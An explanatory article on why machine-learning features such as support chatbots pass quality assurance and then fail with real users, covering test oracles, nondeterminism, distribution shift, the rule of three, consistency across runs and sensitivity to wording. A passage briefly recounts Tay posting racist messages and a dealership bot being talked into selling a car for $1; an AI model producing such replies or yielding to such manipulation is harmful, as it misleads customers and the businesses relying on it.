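# Why machine-learning features pass quality assurance and then fail with real users

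## What does a passing test suite show about a machine-learning feature?

Quality assurance (QA) is the set of checks a software team runs to decide whether a product is fit to release. Most of these checks use a test suite, which is a stored set of inputs, each with a rule for judging the output. QA developed around software whose behaviour programmers write out line by line. Many products now also contain machine-learning features, such as customer service chatbots, card fraud detectors, and summarizers for contracts and policies, which get their behaviour from training on data. Teams put these features through QA too, but some that pass every check still fail with real users.

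### Tests for ordinary software

*Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), gives the standard definitions for several levels of testing. A unit test checks one component in isolation, such as the function that computes a refund. An integration test checks the connection between components, such as whether the refund function passes the right amount to the payment service. An acceptance test checks whether the whole system meets its users' needs, ideally with those users doing the testing. A regression test checks for regressions, which are things that worked before a change and work worse after it.

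In all these tests, the tester picks an input, knows the correct output in advance, and compares it with what the software returns. Whatever decides whether the output is correct is called the test oracle. The literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) states that "a test is only as good as its oracle." A login page has a trivial oracle, because the right password should let the user in and a wrong one should bring up an error message.

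A passing test suite shows less than people tend to think. ISTQB's first principle of testing is that it can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none. Testing every input is impossible for all but trivial programs. The specification may also leave out something users need, in which case software can meet it in full and still disappoint them.

In ordinary software, passing tests on a few inputs is evidence that the code handles many others correctly, because the code consists of explicit rules. If a refund function handles £20 and £30 correctly, a tester can read the code, see that £25 takes the same path, and reasonably decide not to test it. Passing tests are weaker evidence about untested inputs for a machine-learning feature, because its behaviour isn't written as explicit rules that a tester can read.

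### What changes when software learns its behaviour

Nobody writes the rules of a learned model. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) gives the example of an image recognizer that learns patterns from pictures of cats, so there is no line of code about whiskers for a tester to inspect. The inference from £20 and £30 to £25 therefore no longer holds. The model may treat two inputs differently even if they look alike to a person, and reading the source code will not reveal this. Mistakes are also harder to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that a failing test in classical software leads to a location in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's mistake may be somewhere among billions of parameters.

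Teams also have no clear way to tell when they have tested enough. Conventional test tools can measure what share of a program's statements and branches the tests covered. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted equivalent measure for AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Teams instead use their own judgment on each project.

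Results can also vary between runs of the same test. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind current chatbots, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random. Engineers can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same question can get different answers. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the research company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions.

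Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differences between answers to the same prompt to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with traffic. This can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Occasionally a rounding difference changes which token ranks highest, and the text diverges from there. Engineers can write the arithmetic so that batch size makes no difference, and all 1,000 completions then matched. That reduces the server's throughput by roughly a third, according to *GYROval*, and hosted services currently don't guarantee identical answers.

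A single passing test run is one draw from a range of possible results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A team that reruns a failing test until it passes is measuring something close to the 98%, but a customer who needs the feature on three separate days has only a 42% chance that it will work every time.

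Free text is the hardest output to test because it often has no single right answer. Bollineni (2026), in *How to Test Conversational AI*, describes coming to chatbots from traditional testing and getting stuck on the question "Where is the expected result?" A bot asked how to reset a password may point to the Forgot Password option on the login page one time, and the next time tell the user to select Forgot Password and follow the emailed instructions. Both replies are fine, but a test that compares the reply with a stored sentence will fail at least one of them.

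The test oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct. It is older than language models, but they make it much worse. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of answers is acceptable and the range can depend on who is asking. Terragni adds that human labellers may not agree on what a correct answer looks like.

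Teams usually replace the expected sentence with a list of properties, such as "explains how to start the reset", and use a language model, called a grader, to check the output for them. A grader can handle varied wording, but it can also make mistakes. Anthropic advises teams to calibrate graders against human experts, and ISTQB warns that a second AI system may reproduce the biases or errors of the one under test.

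Simpler scoring code goes wrong too. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the scoring code rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the company fixed this and other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive. The suspiciously low score had given someone a reason to look for errors. Scoring code that is too lenient is harder to catch, because people have no reason to read the transcript of a test that passed.

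### Held-out test sets and the same-distribution assumption

A fraud detector avoids some of this because a payment either was fraudulent or wasn't. Engineers check such models mainly with a held-out test set, a group of labelled examples that they keep out of training and use to estimate the model's accuracy. They typically split their data into three parts, one to train the model, one to tune it, and one to test the finished version. They need separate test data because a model can score well on its training examples by memorizing them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

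A test score estimates a feature's accuracy on the kind of data that supplied the test set. It also estimates accuracy in production, the live system with its real users and real data, only if each combination of input and correct answer occurs equally often in both places. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls this assumption a "contract" and says that "deployment often breaks it."

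A difference between P and Q is called a distribution shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) distinguishes the main kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. In semantic shift, the relation between input and answer changes. When this happens over time, as when fraudsters change tactics, it is usually called concept drift.

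A covariate shift alone can lower accuracy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model sorts customer messages by topic and gets 98% of full sentences right but only 70% of terse fragments. If 90% of the held-out messages are full sentences and the rest are fragments, the test score is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 95%. If half of the messages in production are fragments, accuracy there is 84%, even though the model is as accurate on each kind of message as it was in the test.

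Random splitting does not prevent this problem, and it makes the problem hard to see. It ensures that the test set resembles the training set, so any group of users missing from one is missing from the other. A bigger test set from the same source gives a more precise estimate, but still only of accuracy under P. ISTQB requires test data to be representative of operational data, but a score computed on the test data cannot show whether the data meets that requirement.

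Checking a machine-learning feature after release is hard because teams can measure accuracy only where someone knows the right answers. Without those answers, teams monitor proxies such as changes in input statistics. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes these proxies as only weakly correlated with actual loss of performance.

Held-out tests and graded chatbot suites are both offline evaluations, which score a model on stored inputs without live users. In an A/B test, a team gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Anthropic warns that automated offline tests can create false confidence if they do not match real usage, and that A/B tests take days or weeks and need enough traffic.

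### Kaur's claim

In *AI Quietly Breaking Quality?*, a 2025 paper for the Pacific Northwest Software Quality Conference, Reet Kaur argues that standard QA misses "subtle, accumulating errors". She gives three examples. Chatbots do well in testing but then produce biased or offensive replies to real users. Fraud models pass their initial QA but start missing new tactics unless someone retrains them. Summarizers rephrase legal or policy text in ways that change its meaning. In her view, traditional QA often leaves out varied inputs, conversations with several exchanges, and adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke a bad output.

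Kaur runs a security advisory firm and argues as a practitioner. She gives no failure rates and no count of how often a feature that passed its tests went wrong later. Her case studies fit her thesis rather loosely. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages within hours of its launch, and a car dealership's bot agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1 in a conversation that went viral. Neither failure was subtle, and she does not say which tests either bot had passed. Her claims are best taken as hypotheses, some of which may hold up much better than others.

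An error is subtle if the output is plausible and the software neither crashes nor logs an error. A tool that monitors only technical errors will detect a server crash, but it counts a fluent reply that gives the wrong refund deadline as a success.

Kaur does not separate two meanings of "accumulating". Errors can compound within one task, when a mistake becomes the input to later steps. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misreads an instruction at the start and builds on the misreading, with nothing visibly wrong until it falls into an endless loop. Agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve an issue in a software project, so an early mistake can affect many later steps.

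Harm can also add up over many users or months even when no error affects another. If a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a day and misstates a deadline in 1% of them, it misleads 100 customers a day and about 3,000 a month. Most of what Kaur describes builds up this way: more support tickets, more manual correction, and a slow loss of trust. A single long run can expose a compounding error if somebody checks the end result, but a 1% error rate shows up only when someone counts errors over many conversations.

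### One support chatbot, from test suite to release

Suppose a retailer builds a chatbot to reset passwords and issue refunds, and its engineers test it conscientiously. They begin by writing 300 test messages, including "How do I reset my password?" and, if they follow Bollineni's advice, "forgot pwd" and "cant login". In writing these messages, they assume that they can guess how customers write.

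Unit tests of the refund calculation pass, and the team can rely on them about as much as in any other product, because that part is ordinary code. For the integration tests, the engineers use a stand-in for the payment service that responds promptly and in the expected format. They assume that the real service will do the same, even on a busy day.

A passing result also depends on the test's oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. In a test that Anthropic sketches for a refund request, code checks that the bot verified the customer's identity, that the refund was no more than $100 and that the system shows it as processed. These checks are reliable, and the test fails if the bot announces a refund that it never made. A grader judges the rest, including whether the bot explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. A team that relies on this test assumes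 that the grader would notice one wrong date in a courteous paragraph.

Most of the 300 tests consist of a single message and a single reply, and the team runs each test once. The team is assuming that a bot that can answer an opening question can also handle the sixth turn of a muddled conversation, and that another run would give much the same results. The pass rate is 97%. Someone presents that figure on a slide as the share of customers the bot will serve correctly, implicitly assuming that customers will send the same mix of requests as the engineers did.

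Support staff then try the bot for a week and approve it. They know the refund policy, use the company's names for things, and don't want to make the bot misbehave. This kind of acceptance testing is valid only if the staff resemble the public.

The retailer releases the bot, perhaps to a small share of customers first, and watches a dashboard of crashes, response times and error codes. It now assumes that a failure will appear on the dashboard. The things the bot depends on also begin to change. The company that supplies the underlying model may update it, a risk that Kaur lists separately. In December the retailer cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, but nobody updates the document the bot takes its answers from. The test suite still passes because its expected answers come from the same document. A customer types "got this as a gift can i send it back" and receives a friendly reply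 with the old deadline, and the log records a completed conversation.

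## How many tests does it take to find a rare failure?

Suppose the retailer's engineers fix the nine failures, and all 300 tests now pass. The bot may still fail with some customers, but we can calculate a limit on how often. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning one result doesn't help predict the next, and representative, meaning they resemble a random sample of what customers send.

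### The rule of three

Let p be the share of inputs on which a feature fails. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

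For the retailer, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If a company's chatbot passes 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.3%. At a million conversations a day, that chatbot could still fail in up to 3,000 of them. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the company can't tell from these tests.

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 tests is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A team would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

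| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show it | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 300,000 | 10 |

Even a very large number of tests may not turn up a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) lists combinations of model and question template that produced no failures in 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate below 0.003%, about the detection threshold OpenAI gives for its own pre-release testing. But confirming "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

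A clean run of 520 tests is still strong evidence about the rate of a common failure, but it is almost no evidence about the rate of a rare one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean run favors one possible failure rate over another that is twice as high. A clean run of 520 tests is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

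### What breaks the rule

Near-duplicate tests are not independent. If a bot can handle "How do I reset my password?", it can probably handle "How can I reset my password?", so the second test adds little. Statisticians correct for this by computing an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of tests, m is the number in each group of similar tests, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 to 1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9, so its thousands of questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

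A team might write 50 messages and have a language model reword each one until there are 1,000. With the same ρ of 0.9, the effective sample size is about 55. If all 1,000 tests pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly 5%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent tests would give. This correction becomes unreliable when the tests come from very few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual methods then understate the uncertainty, and that some benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources.

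Tests that developers choose are usually not representative. The retailer's engineers invented their messages instead of sampling real ones, and then changed the bot until those messages passed. A fix that works for nine messages may not work for others like them, so the engineers can't claim the 1% bound. Gaps in coverage can matter even more. Suppose 1,000 clean tests cover the kinds of message that make up 80% of traffic, and the bot fails on 5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1%, more than three times the supposed upper bound of about 0.3%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that running the same tests more often cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

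Developers have a good reason to pick hard cases, because hard cases find faults with fewer tests. In an example with invented rates, Bandana Kaur supposes that a procedure provokes a failure 90% of the time in a bad model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. A single attempt without a failure then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary tests for a one-in-1,000 failure. But developers cannot use the pass rate on hard cases to estimate the pass rate in production.

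The rule also assumes that a failing output always fails its test. If a grader catches only half of the failures, a feature that fails at rate p fails tests at rate p/2, and the upper bound doubles to 6/n. A thousand passes are then consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million conversations. A run of 1,000 tests now has less than a 5% chance of catching the one-in-10,000 failure, and a 95% chance requires about 60,000 tests.

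*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for chatbots that carry out transactions with real customers. The grader had a recall of about 0.2, meaning it caught about a fifth of the failures, counted by kind rather than by individual reply. In one batch it reported no failures. The paper concludes that such a result can't be used to estimate the true failure rate unless people have also checked some of the outputs. When a grader reports no failures in n tests, dividing 3/n by its recall gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but only if the recall is known.

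Graders also raise false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for the combined effect:

reported failure rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If a feature fails 0.3% of the time, about 30 of every 10,000 outputs will be bad. A grader that catches half of the failures but also rejects 1% of good outputs will flag about 15 bad outputs and 100 good ones. The reported failure rate will be nearly four times the true rate, even though the grader missed about 15 real failures.

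A team can solve the formula for the true rate if it knows how often the grader misses failures and how often it flags good outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating these error rates from outputs that people have labelled. If only 0.3% of outputs are failures, people would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 30 failures on which to test the grader.

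### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The two chances in Anthropic's example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time are called pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Two bots can both succeed 90% of the time on average but fail in different ways. Suppose Bot A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while Bot B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Over ten runs, Bot A solves practically every task at least once, but it has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of solving any given task all ten times. Bot B solves 90% of tasks at least once, and it solves those same tasks all ten times. One run of each task is enough to expose Bot B's fault, and engineers can then work on it or send those requests to a person. They can't isolate Bot A's failures this way,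 because any customer could encounter one.

Recent measurements show that real models differ in much the same way. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 tasks, such as changing a booking, updating an insurance claim or processing a refund. Each model attempted every task 20 times in conversation with a simulated customer, and code checked whether the company's records were exactly as they should be afterwards. Four of the results are below.

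| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

A team that chose by average success would prefer GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks every time and GPT-5.4 solved only 128. Kimi-K3 solved nearly every task at least once but very few every time. The last column counts tasks with 20 successes. Li and colleagues give a higher headline figure for Kimi-K3, 17.6%, because their formula grants partial credit for tasks it solved 18 or 19 times. Some of the inconsistency arose because the simulated customer's wording varied between runs. But the simulated customer was always cooperative, and real customers aren't.

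In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in an agent that uses GPT-5 to operate a desktop computer. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. They also tried to remove the randomness from three smaller models by using temperature zero and arithmetic that does not depend on batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of the models and fell for the third, from 22% to 17%. All three models still solved fewer tasks consistently than their average success rates suggested.

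Newer models have improved more in accuracy than in consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in two benchmarks. They found that consistency remained low, and that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Small models may have compared well partly because a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it.

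Running the same tasks repeatedly shows how stable a feature is on those tasks, but it doesn't replace testing more tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, a model attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeded in 48% of the attempts. Treating these as 400 separate tests gives a standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an average) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.3 points because there are only 20 tasks, and running each one 100 times would hardly reduce it.

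### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Running the same input many times also shows how likely it is to fail. A single test usually can't distinguish an input that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that never fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these likelihoods to forecast behaviour that testing has not yet produced.

The first step is to estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or, if the behaviour is producing a specific piece of text, by computing the probability that the model assigns to that text. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger sample of queries will usually include some with even higher ones. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest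 values in a sample, describes how quickly the highest probability should rise as the sample grows.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries they expect after release.

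This example uses invented numbers and two points instead of ten. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of failing, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should then fail with a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 with about 1.7%. A team that ran each of its 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures.

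The researchers checked such forecasts on several of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models and the base models behind them, predicting the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, and some errors were much larger, but a clean test run alone gives no forecast of how the worst case will grow.

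The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as production queries, so it also depends on representative tests. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line. With so few points, a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues assume a shape for the extreme end instead of estimating it from data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns about such estimates. With 2,000 prompts, only 100 fell in the extreme end, far below the paper's minimum of 500, yet the fitted curves passed a standard check of fit.

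Sampling hundreds of answers to every query also takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues mostly tested the probability of specific texts, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same unwanted answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk and uses the results in the same kind of forecast.

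### Averages that hide a failing group

A fault can also be rare overall but common within one group of requests. In the invented example below, the retailer compares a new version of its bot with the old one on 1,000 tests.

| Type of request | Tests | Old version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 600 | 570 (95%) | 594 (99%) |
| Ordinary refund | 350 | 329 (94%) | 343 (98%) |
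| Gift return | 50 | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 944 (94.4%) | 967 (96.7%) |

The new version easily passes a release rule that the overall score must not fall, but it now fails 40% of gift returns. If gift returns make up 5% of 10,000 daily conversations, that is 200 failures a day.

Real results can be more lopsided. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average success rate of 32%, but it scored 69% on retail tasks and 8% on car insurance tasks. Improvements can be uneven too. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on business tasks. Its average rose in all five areas of business, but of the 507 individual tasks, it did better on 291 and worse on 126. Only 164 of these changes, counting both gains and losses, were too large to put down to chance.

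A test suite's average result can hide changes between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks for which it already had a recorded result. Many passes became failures and many failures became passes, but these changes roughly cancelled out, so the average barely moved.

Reporting each group separately solves only part of the problem, because each group needs enough tests of its own. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule of three to age and sex groups as well as to whole trials. If all 50 gift-return tests had passed, the upper bound on the failure rate for gift returns would be 6%, even though the bound for the whole suite would be 0.3%. A retailer that wanted the 0.3% bound for each of 20 types of request would need 20,000 tests.

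## What happens when users word their requests differently?

The retailer's engineers mostly wrote complete questions that named the product and the problem. Customers mistype words, write in dialect, leave out the order date, explain at length who the present was for, or paste in a whole order confirmation with broken line breaks. The bot should give the same answer when a change in wording doesn't alter the meaning of the request, and should ask for any fact it needs that the customer has left out.

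### What real requests leave out

The difference between test requests and real ones is easiest to measure for coding assistants, because both the benchmarks and some real sessions are public. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real users with 1,229 benchmark problems. Of the real requests, 88% stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. Most real requests were also casual, while nearly all the benchmark problems were formal.

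The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match real requests and gave both versions to seven models. All seven solved fewer of the rewritten tasks, and their scores fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell the most, from 53.9% to 45.9%. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking a model that cost about two and a half times as much per task.

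Missing facts caused most of the fall in success rates. When Kim and colleagues made the requests casual but kept every fact, success rates did not change significantly. When they removed the description of what the software should have done, success at fixing bugs fell by about 8 points. Removing the steps that reproduce the bug made little difference. A team that only added slang and lower-case letters to its tests would have missed the main problem. The seven models tested did not include the strongest ones available, and they could not ask the user questions.

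Users may not know which facts a model needs. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) followed three junior researchers as they used an AI research assistant for two weeks, and compared the first and last versions of 203 queries that the researchers had reworded. In 176 cases, the last version included information missing from the first, most often about the scope of the question or the correct technical term. The figures cover only reworded queries, so they don't show how often a first attempt is good enough.

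### How far rewording moves a score

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the spacing, separators and capital letters in a prompt could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 points (cited in *Prompt Design at Scale*, 2026). Later studies of newer models have reached different conclusions about how much of the effect is real.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases written by a language model. Depending on the benchmark, the average model gave different answers to different wordings of 15% to 30% of the questions. On MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

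Some of that drop may come from inflated scores on the original questions. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen the older benchmarks during training, but the trend they cite was not statistically significant.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported to the way answers were scored. Many studies search the output for an exact string or compare the probabilities of the answer letters, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can count as wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. When a language model graded the answers instead, the standard deviation across the 12 versions fell from 28 points to about half a point.

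The researchers' own human check is less reassuring. People graded the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 versions of the instructions. For 27% of the questions, some versions led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. These differences largely cancel out in an average, but each customer gets the answer from only one version.

A scoring problem can also be a real fault in the product. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) varied only the requested answer format and collected 140,000 outputs from four models on seven tasks. Some models were far more sensitive to format than others, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether software could read the answer. For example, a refund system that expects 2026-05-03 may reject "the 3rd of May", even though a person can understand it.

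Typing errors cause larger losses than most changes of tone. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one in ten words in questions from four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics. They either replaced a character with one next to it on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent characters.

| Model | Accuracy on clean text | With wrong keys | With swapped characters |
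|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model splits words into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelled one breaks into unusual fragments that take up a disproportionate share of the model's attention. Running a spell-checker first did not reliably restore the lost accuracy. Errors in numbers caused much of the loss on the mathematics questions, though, and some of that loss may be unavoidable because typing 60 instead of 50 changes the question.

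This is consistent with the coding results. When Kim and colleagues made requests casual, they left file names, code and error messages unchanged, so the model still received the most important words.

Medical advice from language models seems to be sensitive to tone as well. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways, including extra spaces, capital letters, typing errors and dramatic language, while keeping the clinical facts. They asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage the problem at home. Because answers vary between runs anyway, they also measured how often the advice changed when they repeated the original message. Altered messages changed the advice about 7 percentage points more often than repetition did, and messages with dramatic language changed it about 13 points more often.

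Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but the models wrongly switched to advising home care about 4 percentage points more often, and women were more likely than men to receive such advice. A test that reported only accuracy would have missed these problems. According to MIT News, the researchers found in follow-up work that the same alterations did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. The models in the study are now old, and a small language model both wrote some of the altered messages and classified the advice.

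### The Oxford study of medical chatbots

All these experiments start from a complete question and alter it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford instead let people write their own messages. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

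Each participant read medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
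| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | no significant difference from people using a model |

The chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming a condition, even though the models could name one almost every time when given the whole scenario. A QA team that tested the models without users would have approved a product that was no better than what people already had.

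Participants left some information out of their messages. One participant with a gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

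Users also failed to name relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about 30 points below its result when working alone. Its users named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, another 30 points or so lower. The chatbots typically suggested a couple of conditions, and most of the suggestions were wrong, so participants had to pick the right one without medical training.

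Simulated users did not predict this result. Language models playing the participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people. Scores on medical exam questions predicted it no better. However, the human participants were acting out an illness, and people who are really in pain may describe it differently. The three models date from 2024, and a newer chatbot might ask more questions before it answers.

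*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) ran a similar comparison on questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. It looked at cases in which GPT-4o alone was right in all 50 attempts but a person using it ended up with a wrong answer. In 64% of those conversations, the model never gave the right answer, often because the person had asked a related but different question.

ChatBench also found a clear benefit from the chatbots. Participants who first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using a model and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Bean and colleagues made a harder comparison, because their control group could search the web.

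Simulated users are nevertheless common in testing because they are cheap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers in a customer service benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers had been too cooperative, giving their details at once and rarely objecting to mistakes. The service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulating the customers with a more capable model did not reliably make them more realistic.

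*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so a team cannot correct the score by subtracting a few points. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer, and the simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. Training the simulator on real conversations helps: in ChatBench, it raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy on the questions used to test GPT-4o from 0.41 to 0.63.

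### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Suppose the retailer trains two models to sort customer messages, and both get 95% of the held-out test set right. Every refund request in the data happens to contain the word "refund". One model has learned to look for that word, and the other has learned a wider range of phrases. Only the second model will send a customer who writes "can i send it back" to the refund team, but the retailer can't tell that from the test scores.

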